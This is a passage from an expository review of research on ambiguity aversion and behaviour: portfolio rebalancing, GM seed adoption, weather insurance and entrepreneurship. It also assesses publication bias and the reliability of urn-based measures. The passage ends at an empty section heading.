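When share prices fall, the fraction of a portfolio in shares falls too, even if the owner does nothing. Suppose a client has €2,500 in riskier funds and €7,500 in euro funds, and the riskier funds lose 20%. The riskier fraction drops from 25% to 21%, a passive change of about −4 percentage points. To get back to 25%, the client has to make an active change by moving €375 from the euro funds into the riskier funds.

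On average, clients offset about 63% of the passive change. The least ambiguity-averse clients offset about 53% and the most averse about 67%. In the example, the least averse would end up with 23.1% in riskier funds and the most averse with 23.7%.

Bianchi and Tallon relate their findings to models of portfolio inertia, in which ambiguity-averse investors keep the same position unless the news is large. These models can fit either more or less trading, depending on whether the position is a constant fraction of wealth or a constant number of shares. Investors who want to hold a constant fraction have to trade, because price changes keep moving their portfolios away from it.

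A separate estimate over 12 months gave a much larger difference. It implies that the least averse clients did not rebalance at all, leaving passive changes fully in place, while the most averse offset about three quarters of each change. The two estimates can both be right about the least averse clients only if those clients offset half of each change within a month and then reversed that rebalancing within the year.

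Some of the passive changes must be errors, which is a further reason for doubt. In the summary statistics they range from −99.9 to +100 percentage points, which would require riskier funds to lose almost all their value or rise enormously, but no client's whole portfolio lost more than 8.6% or gained more than 7.4% in a month.

Such errors can look like rebalancing. Suppose a client does nothing and their riskier fraction stays at 25%, but price changes alone are miscalculated as reducing it to 15%. The data then show a passive change of −10 points and an active change of +10, as if the client had fully offset the price changes. If these errors are larger for volatile funds, they would affect the more averse clients most, because those clients held more volatile portfolios. The rebalancing result is therefore the least secure in the study.

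This result is also hard to reconcile with the American survey, in which ambiguity-averse shareholders were more likely to be net sellers during the financial crisis. The ambiguity-averse French clients moved money into riskier funds after those funds had fallen. The French records cover the crisis, but Bianchi and Tallon did not estimate its effect separately, so their ambiguity-averse clients may have behaved differently in those months.

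### How well the results hold up

The records contain about 35,000 monthly observations, but the ambiguity index varies only between clients, and only 457 clients had complete information. Bianchi and Tallon therefore calculated standard errors that treat all of a client's months as related. When they grouped the observations by month instead, the estimate of +0.7 points for the fraction in riskier funds went from insignificant to significant at the 1% level.

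They also repeated the analysis on different samples. The table gives the change per step on the index.

| Sample or method | Volatility | French minus world exposure | Monthly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | +0.043 | +0.007 | +0.012 |
| One average per client | +0.032 (n.s.) | +0.004 (10%) | +0.017 |
| Clients with more than 100 months of records | +0.034 (n.s.) | +0.008 | +0.010 (n.s.) |
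| No contract younger than eight years | +0.045 | +0.011 (10%) | +0.008 (n.s.) |
| No automatic rebalancing | +0.033 (10%) | +0.006 | +0.014 |
| Records up to December 2006 | +0.046 (10%) | +0.004 (10%) | +0.015 (10%) |

Here "n.s." means not significant, and "10%" means significant only at that level. All the estimates have the same sign as the main ones and most are close to them in size, so the loss of significance comes largely from smaller samples. The result for home bias is more robust than those for volatility and returns.

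The survey also asked about ambiguous losses, using bets that could cost €1,000. The index based on these questions was not significantly related to volatility or home bias. If clients avoided ambiguous funds because they feared losing money, one would expect their answers about losses to predict their choices at least as well as their answers about gains.

Every client in the sample already had a contract, which limits what the study can show about people in general. It cannot show whether ambiguity aversion keeps people from buying such products at all. The sample also excludes anyone who left after the crisis, because the institution listed only clients who still had a contract at the end of 2010. Giving more weight to the kinds of clients who were likely to have shorter records made little difference, but that adjustment relies on the characteristics of people who stayed.

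A greater problem is that, as with the American crisis sales, investors answered the questions after the behaviour. Someone whose funds had fluctuated wildly for eight years might have come to dislike unknown odds as a result. Bianchi and Tallon find similar estimates for 2002 to 2006 and take this as a sign that attitudes last, but experience in those early years could still have influenced answers in 2010.

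### How one theory fits several results

Ambiguity aversion can explain both the home bias and the lack of an effect on the fraction held in riskier funds. Suppose clients see French funds as hardly ambiguous and world funds as very ambiguous. A mildly averse client with €2,300 to put into riskier funds might split it equally between the two, while a strongly averse client might put it all into French funds. Both would hold the same fraction in riskier funds, but the second would have more home bias and a more volatile portfolio.

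However, the theory would also have fitted a lower fraction in riskier funds, and therefore lower volatility, if clients found all shares ambiguous. It could even have fitted a tilt towards foreign funds if clients found foreign markets clearer. Bianchi and Tallon did not ask clients how ambiguous they found each market. They inferred this from the literature, which usually assumes that domestic shares seem less ambiguous. Because so few results could have contradicted the theory, the findings support it only weakly.

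The study's emphasis also changed. In the abstract of the 2014 draft, Bianchi and Tallon listed riskier portfolios "conditional on participation", contrarian rebalancing and higher returns, but not home bias. By 2017 home bias had become the main explanation for the extra risk. Checking whether a surprising result has a sensible cause is good practice, but it means that home bias is partly an interpretation of the volatility result, not a separate confirmed prediction.

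Economists had used ambiguity aversion to explain home bias long before this study, and the American survey found the same pattern in a different country, with real prizes and a different measure of foreign holdings. Neither the survey nor the account records would be convincing alone, but their agreement makes home bias the best supported of the French findings.

### German brokerage clients and ambiguous markets

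Because the French index was fixed for each client, the study was mostly limited to comparing different people. Another approach is to examine how the same people respond when the whole market becomes more ambiguous. In the alpha-maxmin model, a wider plausible range lowers a share's value more for investors who are more ambiguity-averse, so they should react more strongly. Testing this prediction requires knowing only that ambiguity has risen for everyone, not which assets each person finds familiar.

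Kostopoulos, Meyer and Uhr (2022), in *Ambiguity about volatility and investor behavior*, used the trading records of more than 100,000 clients of a large German online brokerage between March 2010 and December 2015. They measured ambiguity with the V-VSTOXX, an index of how much traders' expectations of price fluctuations in large euro-area shares are likely to change. This makes it a rough measure of unclear odds rather than high risk.

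When this ambiguity rose, clients traded more and took less risk, and the reduction in risk did not reverse over the following days. Kostopoulos and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured ambiguity by how much professional forecasters disagreed, and it remained when they controlled for measures based on newspapers and other market data.

Most of this evidence concerns the average client, and the trading records do not show clients' attitudes to ambiguity. An earlier version of the study, *Ambiguity and investor behavior* (Kostopoulos, Meyer and Uhr, 2020), makes explicit that the link to individual attitudes comes from a survey. Clients whose answers showed ambiguity aversion reacted more to increases in ambiguity, as the theory predicts. This result depends on the clients who answered the survey and on how well the questions measured their attitudes, so the total of 100,000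 accounts is a poor guide to its precision.

Increased trading seems to conflict with models in which ambiguity makes people keep their holdings unchanged. Mukerji, Ozsoylev and Tallon (2018), in *Trading Ambiguity*, offer a theoretical explanation based on a version of the smooth model. If every investor were equally averse to ambiguity, a rise in ambiguity would lower prices but give nobody a reason to trade. When investors differ, the more averse want to sell at prices that the less averse are willing to pay. Ambiguity can then both increase trading and move small investors towards safer assets, as the German records show.

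The German and French results differ on how ambiguity-averse investors respond when prices fall and ambiguity rises together. The averse German clients cut their risk more than others, like the Americans who sold in the crisis. The averse French clients restored more of the risk that falling prices had removed. Customers of an online brokerage choose to trade for themselves, whereas holders of a savings contract may check it a few times a year. The two studies also relate behaviour to different events. Still, the two sets of records do not both support the claim that ambiguity-averse investors sell when markets become unclear.

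### Measuring ambiguity in markets instead of people

Some studies that link ambiguity to share ownership do not measure anyone's attitude to ambiguity. Antoniou, Harris and Zhang (2015), in *Ambiguity aversion and stock market participation*, treated the market as more ambiguous when experts' forecasts were further apart. Researchers can calculate such a measure for many years of data without asking households about bets.

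If households buy fewer shares when forecasts diverge, the cause may be that the average household dislikes ambiguity. But forecasts may also diverge most when the economy is weak, and households that expect low returns or worry about their jobs would buy fewer shares anyway. Even without this problem, the result would describe only the average response. It would not show whether people who prefer the known urn are the ones who stay out of the stock market, which a laboratory measure must predict to be useful. The survey part of the German study is an attempt to connect the average response to individual attitudes, because it combines a measure of ambiguity in the market with a measure of each person's attitude to ambiguity.

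As of late 2026, the French and German studies appear to be the only ones that match people's measured ambiguity attitudes to account records. Larger recent studies ask people what they own. *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2025), for example, measured the attitudes of about 2,200 Dutch people in up to six survey waves, but took their holdings from the panel's own questionnaires. Tax records would be better than account records. In Sweden they have let researchers see a household's entire portfolio, including the roughly 90% that the French institution could not see, but nobody seems to have combined them with a measure of ambiguity aversion.

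## Saving, insurance, farming and business ownership

If urn scores measure a lasting attitude to unknown odds, they should be related to more than decisions about shares. People also face unknown odds when they plant a new crop, insure a harvest or run a business. Researchers have tested whether ambiguity aversion is related to each of these decisions, and to saving, with mixed results.

### Saving among schoolchildren

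Sutter, Kocher and colleagues (2011), in *Impatience and Uncertainty*, tested 661 pupils aged 10 to 18 at three Austrian schools. They ran the experiment in class and no pupil opted out, so the sample did not consist only of volunteers. Pupils could bet on the colour of a ball from a bag with ten white and ten orange balls, or from a bag with twenty balls in an unknown mix. For each bag they chose 20 times between the bet, which usually paid €10, and a certain amount that rose from €0.50 to €10. The point where a pupil switched to the certain amount gave the value of the bet. If *K* is the value of the known bag and *U* that of the unknown one, ambiguity aversion is

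(*K* − *U*)/(*K* + *U*)

A pupil who valued the known bag at €4.50 and the unknown one at €3.50 would score 0.125, close to the average of 0.13.

Unlike a matching probability, this score depends on how the pupil values money. Suppose two pupils treat the unknown bag like a known 40% chance. If the first values money in proportion to the amount, the known bag is worth €5 and the unknown bag €4, so the score is 0.11. If the second values money by the square root of the amount, the bags are worth €2.50 and €1.60, and the score is 0.22. Extreme answers also produce odd scores. The 38 pupils who refused every bet on both bags count as neutral towards ambiguity, while the 36 who refused every bet on the unknown bag alone get very high scores.

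Sutter and colleagues also measured impatience by asking pupils to choose between money now and more money later. They related the scores of the 639 pupils with consistent answers to five outcomes: saving, smoking, drinking, body mass index and, for 389 of them, the school's grade for conduct.

Impatience predicted most of these outcomes. Pupils who were one standard deviation more impatient were 2.5 percentage points less likely to save money and 2.5 points more likely to spend it on alcohol, and their conduct was worse. Ambiguity aversion had no significant relation with saving. Its only clear link was with smoking. Pupils who were one standard deviation more ambiguity averse were 0.4 percentage points less likely to spend money on cigarettes. Even if ambiguity aversion were unrelated to all five outcomes, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one result significant at the 10% level,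 assuming independent tests. The smoking result was also no longer significant when Sutter and colleagues used the pupils' reports, collected about six months later, of how often they smoked. Sutter and colleagues (2013) published the study in the *American Economic Review*, again with impatience as the main result.

The lack of a link with saving is weak evidence against the theory. Keeping pocket money in a drawer or a bank account involves almost no ambiguity, so a pupil who dislikes ambiguity has no reason to save less. Farming is a better test, because a farmer who tries a new seed does not know how it will perform.

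### When a new product adds ambiguity and when it removes it

A new seed can be more ambiguous than the old one because nobody nearby has grown it, or less ambiguous because it protects the crop against something the farmer cannot predict. In *The Roles of Risk and Ambiguity in Technology Adoption*, Barham, Chavas and colleagues model a farmer who takes the expected profit from each technology, subtracts one amount for risk and another for ambiguity, and adopts the new technology if its result is higher. Ambiguity aversion therefore slows adoption only if the amount subtracted for ambiguity is larger for the new technology.

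Suppose a farmer expects conventional corn to earn $300 an acre but considers any average from $260 to $340 plausible because insects are hard to predict. In the alpha-maxmin model, the value of each seed is again the midpoint of its range minus (α − ½) times the width of the range.

| Seed | Midpoint | Width | Value if α is 0.5 | Value if α is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | $300 | $80 | $300 | $276 |
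| Insect-resistant and well understood | $290 | $20 | $290 | $284 |
| New and unfamiliar | $310 | $140 | $310 | $268 |

A farmer who is neutral towards ambiguity would switch to the unfamiliar seed but not to the insect-resistant one, while an ambiguity-averse farmer would do the opposite. Findings that ambiguity-averse farmers adopt late and findings that they adopt early could therefore both support the theory, provided the researchers know which kind of seed they are studying.

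### Potatoes and maize in Peru

In *Ambiguity Aversion as a Predictor of Technology Choice*, Engle-Warnick, Escobal and Laszlo (2007) expected new seeds to add ambiguity. In February 2006 they tested 160 farmers in seven communities in Peru, most of whom grew mainly potatoes or maize. Each farmer chose five times between a gamble with hidden odds and one with the same two prizes at fifty-fifty odds. The fifty-fifty gamble cost 0.50 soles (about 15 US cents) more. A farmer's ambiguity aversion score was the number of times they paid for the fifty-fifty odds, and the average was 2.35.

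This score is crude. In one of the five choices both prizes were 26 soles, so there was no ambiguity to avoid and paying was a mistake. In a separate set of five choices, the farmers made an average of 1.8 mistakes, each time picking a gamble that was worse in every outcome.

Engle-Warnick and colleagues then asked what the farmers had planted the previous year and looked at two outcomes for each farmer's main crop. The estimates below are for 133 farmers and control for risk aversion, education, land, experience and other characteristics.

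| Outcome | Change per extra payment to avoid ambiguity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Planted at least one modern variety | −2.3 points | 2.6 points |
| Planted more than one variety | −10.5 points | 4.0 points |

The first outcome is the direct test, and it shows no clear link with ambiguity aversion. The second shows a large one. Farmers whose ambiguity aversion was one standard deviation higher (about 1.6 payments) were about 17 percentage points less likely to plant several varieties. Risk aversion predicted neither outcome.

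Engle-Warnick and colleagues give more weight to the second outcome because farmers may have misreported the names of their seeds, which would make it harder to tell modern varieties from traditional ones. They argue that farmers know the odds for traditional varieties, so ambiguity aversion should affect the number of varieties planted only if some are new. On this reasoning, planting several varieties is a sign of willingness to experiment.

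The regional figures make this doubtful. On the coast, 64% of farmers grew a modern variety but only 11% grew more than one variety. In the highlands, 20% grew a modern variety and 53% grew more than one variety. The regressions compare farmers within the same session, so the regional gap does not produce the result. But the gap suggests that many farmers who mixed varieties were mixing traditional ones. If so, it is unclear why ambiguity aversion should have discouraged them from mixing.

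### Genetically modified seed in the United States

In 2010, Barham and colleagues recruited 191 corn and soybean farmers in Minnesota and Wisconsin and asked when they had first planted genetically modified (GM) corn and soybeans, both on sale since 1996. GM soybeans tolerate a weedkiller, which makes weeds easier to control. GM corn may have that trait, resistance to insects, or both. Farmers can see weeds and predict where they will grow, but insect attacks are hard to observe and predict. Barham and colleagues therefore reasoned that GM corn reduces ambiguity and GM soybeans do not.

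In the experiment, farmers made eleven choices between a certain $10 and a bet on a chip drawn from a bag. A red chip always paid $20, and the payment for a black chip fell from $10 in the first choice to nothing in the last. The farmers did this once with an unknown mix of chips and once with 50 red and 50 black. Barham and colleagues calculated a coefficient of risk aversion from the point where each farmer switched to the certain $10. They defined ambiguity aversion as the coefficient for the unknown mix minus the coefficient for the 50-50 mix. For example, a farmer who first refused the bet on the 50-50 mix when black paid $5 has a coefficient of 1.00. If the same farmer first refused the bet on the unknown mix when black paid $6.50, that coefficient is 1.86, and the ambiguity aversion score is 0.86.

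Only 123 farmers answered both sets of questions consistently. Of these, 34% were ambiguity-averse, 38% neutral and 28% ambiguity-seeking, and their average attitude did not differ significantly from neutral.

Among farmers who had not yet adopted GM corn, those who were one standard deviation more ambiguity-averse were 50% more likely to adopt it in any given period. For GM soybeans, they were 13% more likely, and the difference was not statistically significant in most versions of the analysis. Ambiguity aversion therefore sped up adoption, mainly of GM corn, which may protect against insects.

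The contrast between the crops is less certain than it appears from these figures. When Barham and colleagues tested whether the two estimates differed, the p-value ranged from 0.03 to 0.16 depending on the controls. They also did not ask farmers which traits their corn had. In Wisconsin, 78% of the GM corn planted in 2000 and 64% of that planted in 2010 was insect-resistant, so some early adopters must have bought corn without that trait.

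The estimate also depends on how the choices are scored. A one-row difference between the two bags adds 1.90 to the score of a farmer who refuses almost every bet, but only 0.09 to that of a farmer who accepts almost every one, so a few very cautious farmers can dominate the estimate. When Barham and colleagues used the row number as the score instead, the estimate kept its sign but was sometimes no longer statistically significant.

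Another possible explanation for early adoption is that people who dislike ambiguity look for more information and so discover good products sooner. Barham and colleagues reply that this should have sped up the adoption of GM soybeans as well. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on the uncertain difference between the two crops. Participation was also low, with about 15% of the farmers they contacted coming to the winter sessions and 5% to the summer ones.

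Most earlier work had found the opposite relationship. Barham and colleagues cite an experiment by Ross and co-authors in Laos, where ambiguity aversion deterred farmers from adopting non-glutinous rice. They suggest that American farmers have good information about new seeds from dealers and field trials, so they focus on the seed's effect on the harvest, whereas farmers in poorer countries find the seed itself ambiguous. This explanation fits the theory, but Barham and colleagues call the corn result "this unusual finding", and neither they nor the Peruvian team measured how ambiguous the farmers found each seed.

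### Insurance that may not pay

A policy that covered every loss would remove ambiguity about the harvest, so ambiguity-averse farmers should value it more than others do. Insurers rarely offer this to small farmers because checking each field is too expensive. They instead offer partial insurance, such as a policy that pays whenever a weather station records too little rain. Because payment doesn't depend on the buyer's own crop, a farmer may lose the harvest and receive nothing.

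Suppose a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and 50 in a bad one, and one year in five is bad. A policy costs 8 and pays 40 in one year out of five, so its price equals its average payment. The farmer has logarithmic utility, the moderate risk aversion used earlier. The table gives the certain income the farmer would find equally good.

| Chance that the policy pays in a bad year | Equivalent certain income |
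|---|---|
| No policy | 87.1 |
| 90% | 89.4 |
| 60% | 87.7 |
| 30% | 86.1 |

If the chance that the policy pays out after a failed harvest is 30%, the farmer is worse off with it than without insurance, because they often pay the premium and receive nothing in the years when money is shortest. A farmer who is sure that the chance is 60% buys the policy, but a maxmin farmer who considers anything from 30% to 90% plausible does not, because they judge it by the worst plausible case. Farmers can narrow the range for a familiar crop by comparing their past harvests with past rainfall, but they can't do this for a new seed. Insurance is therefore least attractive to ambiguity-averse farmers for the new seeds it is meant to encourage them to try.

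Bryan (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion Decreases the Impact of Partial Insurance*, makes this argument formally and includes loans in it, since a lender who cannot recover a debt after a failed harvest has in effect insured the borrower. In a field trial in Malawi, researchers offered about 800 maize and groundnut farmers a loan for high-yielding seeds for the 2006 season, but half of them had to buy rainfall insurance with it. A third of the farmers offered the plain loan took it. Take-up of the insured loan was 13 percentage points lower, which is a puzzle because the insurance was sold at a fair price and risk-averse people should value it.

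Bryan tested the theory with data from two randomised trials, in Malawi and Kenya, and both sets of data fitted its predictions. Bryan argues that ambiguity aversion may cost farmers a substantial amount of income. Randomising insurance offers shows the effect of the offer, but ambiguity aversion itself cannot be randomised, so the finding about attitudes is still a correlation and could reflect another trait, such as distrust of the lender.

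Distrust and ambiguity are hard to separate in insurance because the buyer has to judge whether the company will pay. *Do You Trust Your Insurer?*, a theoretical article, finds that an ambiguity-averse person should buy less cover when the chance that the insurer will pay is ambiguous.

More recently, Lwiza and Barkley (2025), in *Ambiguity aversion and the adoption of weather index-based insurance*, had 291 coffee farmers in Uganda make choices with real payments that measured both their ambiguity attitudes and their willingness to buy weather insurance. Purchases fell from round to round, and fell more among ambiguity-averse farmers, which is the same direction as Bryan's result. However, the farmers bought the insurance inside the experiment, so the study relates one experimental choice to another. The same is true of *Compound-risk Aversion, Ambiguity and the Willingness to Pay for Microinsurance*,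 which treats weather insurance as a two-stage gamble, first on whether the harvest fails and then on whether the policy pays. In its experiments with cotton farmers in Mali, 57% disliked two-stage gambles.

### Business owners

People who run their own company often have much of their wealth in it, and its odds of success are very unclear. If ambiguity aversion kept people out of such investments, entrepreneurs should be less ambiguity averse than everyone else.

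Two large experiments found no difference in ambiguity aversion between entrepreneurs and other people. *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty* (Holm, Opper and Nee, 2013) compared 700 chief executives from the Yangzi delta region of China with a control group of 200. The executives were more willing to accept uncertainty about other people's behaviour in tasks involving competition or trust, but their attitudes to risk and ambiguity did not differ from the control group's. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2016) compared entrepreneurs with managers and employees, 2,288 people in all. Entrepreneurs described themselves as less risk-averse, but in tasks with real payments they differed only in being less averse to losses.

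These results do not rule out a small difference, because an experiment with 700 people in one group and 200 in the other can reliably detect only a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation or more. The competence hypothesis could also reconcile the results with the theory, since a baker who opens a bakery may feel that the odds in baking are fairly clear. In that case, urn scores would be of little use for predicting who starts a business.

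### How selective publication could distort the record

The table lists the studies in this section. "Link" means a statistically significant relation with ambiguity aversion or, for Bryan, data that fit the predicted relation.

| Study | Sample | Outcome | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutter and colleagues | 639 Austrian pupils | Saving money | No |
| Sutter and colleagues | 639 Austrian pupils | Smoking | Weak, less likely |
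| Engle-Warnick and colleagues | 133 Peruvian farmers | Planting a modern variety | No |
| Engle-Warnick and colleagues | 133 Peruvian farmers | Planting several varieties | Yes, less likely |
| Ross and co-authors | Farmers in Laos | Adopting non-glutinous rice | Yes, less likely |
| Barham and colleagues | 121 American farmers | Adopting GM corn | Yes, earlier |
| Barham and colleagues | 101 American farmers | Adopting GM soybeans | Mostly not |
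| Bryan | Farmers in Malawi and Kenya | Response to partial insurance | Yes, weaker |
| Lwiza and Barkley | 291 Ugandan farmers | Buying insurance in an experiment | Yes, less likely |
| Holm, Opper and Nee | 900 people in China | Running a company | No |
| Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag | 2,288 people | Owning a business | No |

Every study that set out to test whether attitudes to uncertainty affect farming or insurance reports a link for at least one outcome. The studies without a convincing link reported other findings, on impatience in Austria, competition and trust in China, and losses in the comparison of entrepreneurs with managers. This pattern would be expected if teams that find no effect of ambiguity aversion, and have no other result, struggle to publish or never write the paper. It could also arise because researchers choose to study ambiguity aversion where it is likely to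 matter, such as in farming.

The number of unreported tests could be large. *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?* (Li, Fairley and Fenneman, 2024) lists 69 experimental studies from about a decade that used Ellsberg's set-up, mostly in leading journals. A team running such an experiment can easily add a question about savings or insurance, and need not report it if the answers are unrelated to measured ambiguity aversion.

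Selection can also happen within a study. The 2007 working paper on Peru reports both outcomes. The abstract of the published article, *Ambiguity Aversion and Portfolio Choice in Small-Scale Peruvian Farming* (Engle Warnick, Escobal and Laszlo, 2011), mentions only the one that showed a link. A table compiled from abstracts would therefore show one success and no failure. Some outcomes in the American household survey study were also replaced between drafts.

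Selective publication makes effects look larger as well as more common. Suppose the true effect on some financial choice is a drop of 2 percentage points, and many teams study it with samples as precise as the Dutch one. Fewer than one in four would detect the effect, because an estimate would have to be at least 3.3 points to be statistically significant. If journals published only those results, the average published effect would be about 4.3 points, more than twice the true one. The farming studies are smaller than the Dutch survey, so their large estimates are the most prone to this exaggeration.

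Because the theory allows a new seed to either add or remove ambiguity, researchers can explain a significant result in either direction, and only a null result is hard to publish. Statisticians often look for unpublished studies by checking whether small samples report larger effects than big ones, but that requires outcomes on a common scale, and these studies measure things as different as cigarettes and corn. It would be more useful for researchers to register the outcome and the expected direction of the effect before collecting data, and to ask participants how ambiguous they find the product.

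## How repeatable the measures are

Error in the scores makes the link between ambiguity aversion and behaviour look weaker than it is, which is the opposite of what selective publication does. If people would answer the same urn question differently next week, today's answers cannot predict much, even if their real attitude strongly affects how they invest. Researchers can estimate this error by measuring the same people more than once.

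### Reliability, attenuation and sample size

Suppose each score is the sum of a lasting attitude and an error that changes from one measurement to the next. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the lasting attitude. If the attitude has a variance of 30 and the error a variance of 70, the reliability is 0.30. When everyone takes the test twice and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the reliability, because the two sets share only the lasting attitude.

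Error also shrinks the correlation between the scores and any other variable, which statisticians call attenuation. The expected size is

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

If account records show share ownership without error, that outcome has a reliability of 1. If the true correlation between ambiguity aversion and share ownership is 0.10, and the ambiguity aversion score has a reliability of 0.30, the expected measured correlation is then 0.10 × √0.30, or about 0.055.

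Small correlations take large samples to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a result that is significant at the 5% level, a study needs roughly (2.8/*r*)² people, where *r* is the correlation it can expect to measure. The table applies this formula to a true correlation of 0.10.

| Reliability of the score | Expected correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no error) | 0.100 | 780 |
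| 0.69 | 0.083 | 1,140 |
| 0.30 | 0.055 | 2,600 |
| 0.17 | 0.041 | 4,600 |

In the main American result, share ownership falls by 2.0 percentage points for each standard deviation of ambiguity aversion. Because 23% of people owned shares, ownership has a standard deviation of 42 points, so the result corresponds to a correlation of about −0.05. If the urn score had a reliability of 0.30, the true correlation with the lasting attitude would be about −0.09, and ownership would fall by 3.7 points for each standard deviation of that attitude.

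If reliability were the same and the true correlation were 0.10, a sample as large as the American one would produce a significant result about five times in six. A sample the size of the Dutch survey (666 people) would do so about three times in ten, and one the size of the French study (457 clients) about one time in five.

Scaling up published estimates in this way also enlarges any exaggeration that selective publication has caused.

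### An urn task in 30 countries

*Off the charts* (l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues, 2018) reports the same experiment run with 2,939 students in 30 countries in 2011 and 2012. The students valued bets on two urns of eight balls each. The balls in the transparent urn were numbered 1 to 8, and the students could not see the numbers on the balls in the opaque urn. They chose between each bet and a series of sure amounts of money, and the point where they switched showed how much they valued the bet.

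The ambiguity premium is the value of the known bet minus the value of the ambiguous one, divided by the difference between the two possible payments. A student who values a bet paying €20 or nothing at €11 with the transparent urn and at €9 with the opaque one has a premium of 0.10.

In every country, students were ambiguity-averse on average when they could win money, but individual students' answers were much less consistent. Two ambiguity premiums from the same student had an expected correlation of only 0.15 to 0.18, compared with 0.38 to 0.40 for the values of bets with known odds.

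Some of this irregularity may be genuine, because a-insensitive people react differently to likely and unlikely wins. But even when l'Haridon and colleagues let the effect of the likelihood of winning vary by student, it accounted for only 19% of the variation within students for gains and about 10% for losses. In similar models of bets with known odds, the figure was about 75%.

A stricter check used pairs of nearly identical bets. One bet paid €20 or nothing, and the other paid €20 or €5 with the same chances. The table gives the correlation between students' answers to the two bets in each pair, including the matching pairs for losses.

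| Pair of bets | Value with known odds | Value with unknown odds | Ambiguity premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 chance of the larger gain | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 7/8 chance of the larger gain | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 1/8 chance of the larger loss | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 7/8 chance of the larger loss | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.35 |

Students valued ambiguous bets about as consistently as known ones, yet the difference between the two values was less consistent than either. Subtraction causes much of this. A student who dislikes gambles gives low values to both urns, and subtracting one from the other removes this stable dislike but keeps the errors from both answers. If both values have the same variance and a reliability of *r*, and their correlation with each other is *c*, the difference between them has a reliability of

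(*r* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

With an *r* of 0.69 and a *c* of 0.50, for example, the difference has a reliability of only 0.38.

Matching probabilities avoid the subtraction because people compare the two urns directly, so the American and Dutch scores may be more reliable than the scores from this experiment. l'Haridon and colleagues doubt that the advantage is large. In an analysis of the American matching probabilities, differences in the likelihood of winning explained 43% of the variation within people, more than in their own experiment but far less than the 75% for known odds. Students' answers in their experiment contradicted each other in 22% to 28% of the comparisons between similar bets, within the range of the American survey's consistency checks.

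### What personal characteristics explain

Sex, age, grades, field of study and cultural attitudes together explained 2.7% of the variation between students in ambiguity attitudes for gains and 3.6% for losses. Few of the relations were significant, and most of those differed between gains and losses. For example, women were more ambiguity-averse than men about gains, but not about losses.

The figure could be this low for two reasons. Ambiguity attitudes may be a personal trait that has little to do with age or education, in which case they could still predict financial behaviour. Or the scores may contain so much error that nothing explains them well. The low correlations between nearly identical bets suggest that error is a substantial part of the explanation, but they do not rule out the first reason.

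Measurement error could also explain why some earlier studies found no relation between ambiguity aversion and behaviour. l'Haridon and colleagues mention a large field experiment in India in which Giné, Townsend and Vickery (2008) found no correlation between ambiguity aversion and buying rainfall insurance. The African insurance studies, by contrast, did find a link.

Differences between countries made up less than 1% of all the variation, but national income, legal history, geography and similar variables explained 85% of those differences for gains and 45% for losses. Students in richer countries were more ambiguity-averse about gains. Country averages are less noisy than individual measures because, with roughly a hundred students per country, individual errors largely cancel out. Some of the fit is probably luck, though, because there were only 30 countries and many possible explanations.

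Averaging can help with individuals too. If one answer has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* answers has a reliability of

*k* × *r*/(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If one question has a reliability of 0.17, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.55 for six questions and 0.69 for eleven. Surveys that rely on a single fifty-fifty urn save time but are less reliable. The formula assumes, however, that errors are independent across questions. If someone misunderstands the task or is in an unusual mood, all their answers from that session will share the error, and asking more questions will not remove it.

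### How many people are really ambiguity-averse

Noise also makes it hard to tell who is ambiguity-averse. Someone who chooses at random between two urns picks the one with known odds half the time, so even when most people pick that urn, many of them may have no particular attitude to ambiguity.

Stahl (2014), in *Heterogeneity of Ambiguity Preferences*, analysed participants individually instead of treating them as one average person, and found that the vast majority were not significantly ambiguity-averse. Duersch, Römer and Roth (2013), in *Intertemporal stability of ambiguity preferences*, report that in an earlier version of that study about 60% of participants chose almost at random, 26% behaved as standard theory predicts, and 12% were ambiguity-averse. Yet 70% of participants had made the ambiguity-averse choice in Ellsberg's two-colour problem and 55% in his three-colour one.

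As with the Berkeley portfolio experiment, a person who shows no significant aversion is not necessarily neutral. But if most answers are close to random, any relation between urn scores and share ownership in a survey has to come from a minority of respondents, and the other respondents' scores weaken it.

### The same urn two months later

People can answer consistently within an hour and still change their minds over a longer period. Duersch and colleagues tested this with Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which held ten yellow balls and twenty that were green or blue in unknown proportions. Students bet first on yellow or blue, and then on either "yellow or green" or "blue or green". Those who chose yellow and then "blue or green" bet on a known number of balls both times and counted as ambiguity-averse. Those who made the opposite choices counted as ambiguity-seeking, and the rest as neutral.

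Of 110 people who took part in an experiment in Heidelberg in November 2012, 105 came back about two months later. Some of the urns were the same both times, so a student who changed their answer about one of these was not responding to a different urn. To show that the urns were the same, the experimenters photographed them in front of the students, with a unique time stamp in each picture, and sent out the pictures afterwards.

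Duersch, Römer and Roth (2017) report in the published version of *Intertemporal stability of uncertainty preferences* that 57% of choices were stable over two months, compared with 75% when students made the choices back-to-back. These percentages overstate stability because some answers match by chance. Across all tasks, about 54% of choices were ambiguity-averse, 37% neutral and 10% seeking, and two unrelated sets of answers with those proportions would match about 44% of the time. Agreement was therefore only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect over two months, and slightly more than half of the way over a few minutes.

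The coarse classification cannot explain why agreement was lower after two months. A tiny change in attitude can move a student who is almost indifferent from "averse" to "neutral", but that would also affect choices made minutes apart.

In January, the experimenters also paid students for remembering what they had chosen in November, and 58% remembered correctly. The choices of those who remembered were not significantly less consistent after two months. Perhaps people with a firm attitude both remember it and keep to it. Or they may have repeated the answer they remembered to appear consistent, in which case the 57% overstates how stable attitudes are.

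The same students' risk attitudes did not become significantly less consistent over the two months. The instability of ambiguity attitudes matters for the studies of American crisis sales and French account records, because both relate urn answers to behaviour from years earlier. If ambiguity attitudes change within two months, an urn score is only a rough guide to a person's attitude several years earlier.

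### Correcting for error with a second measurement

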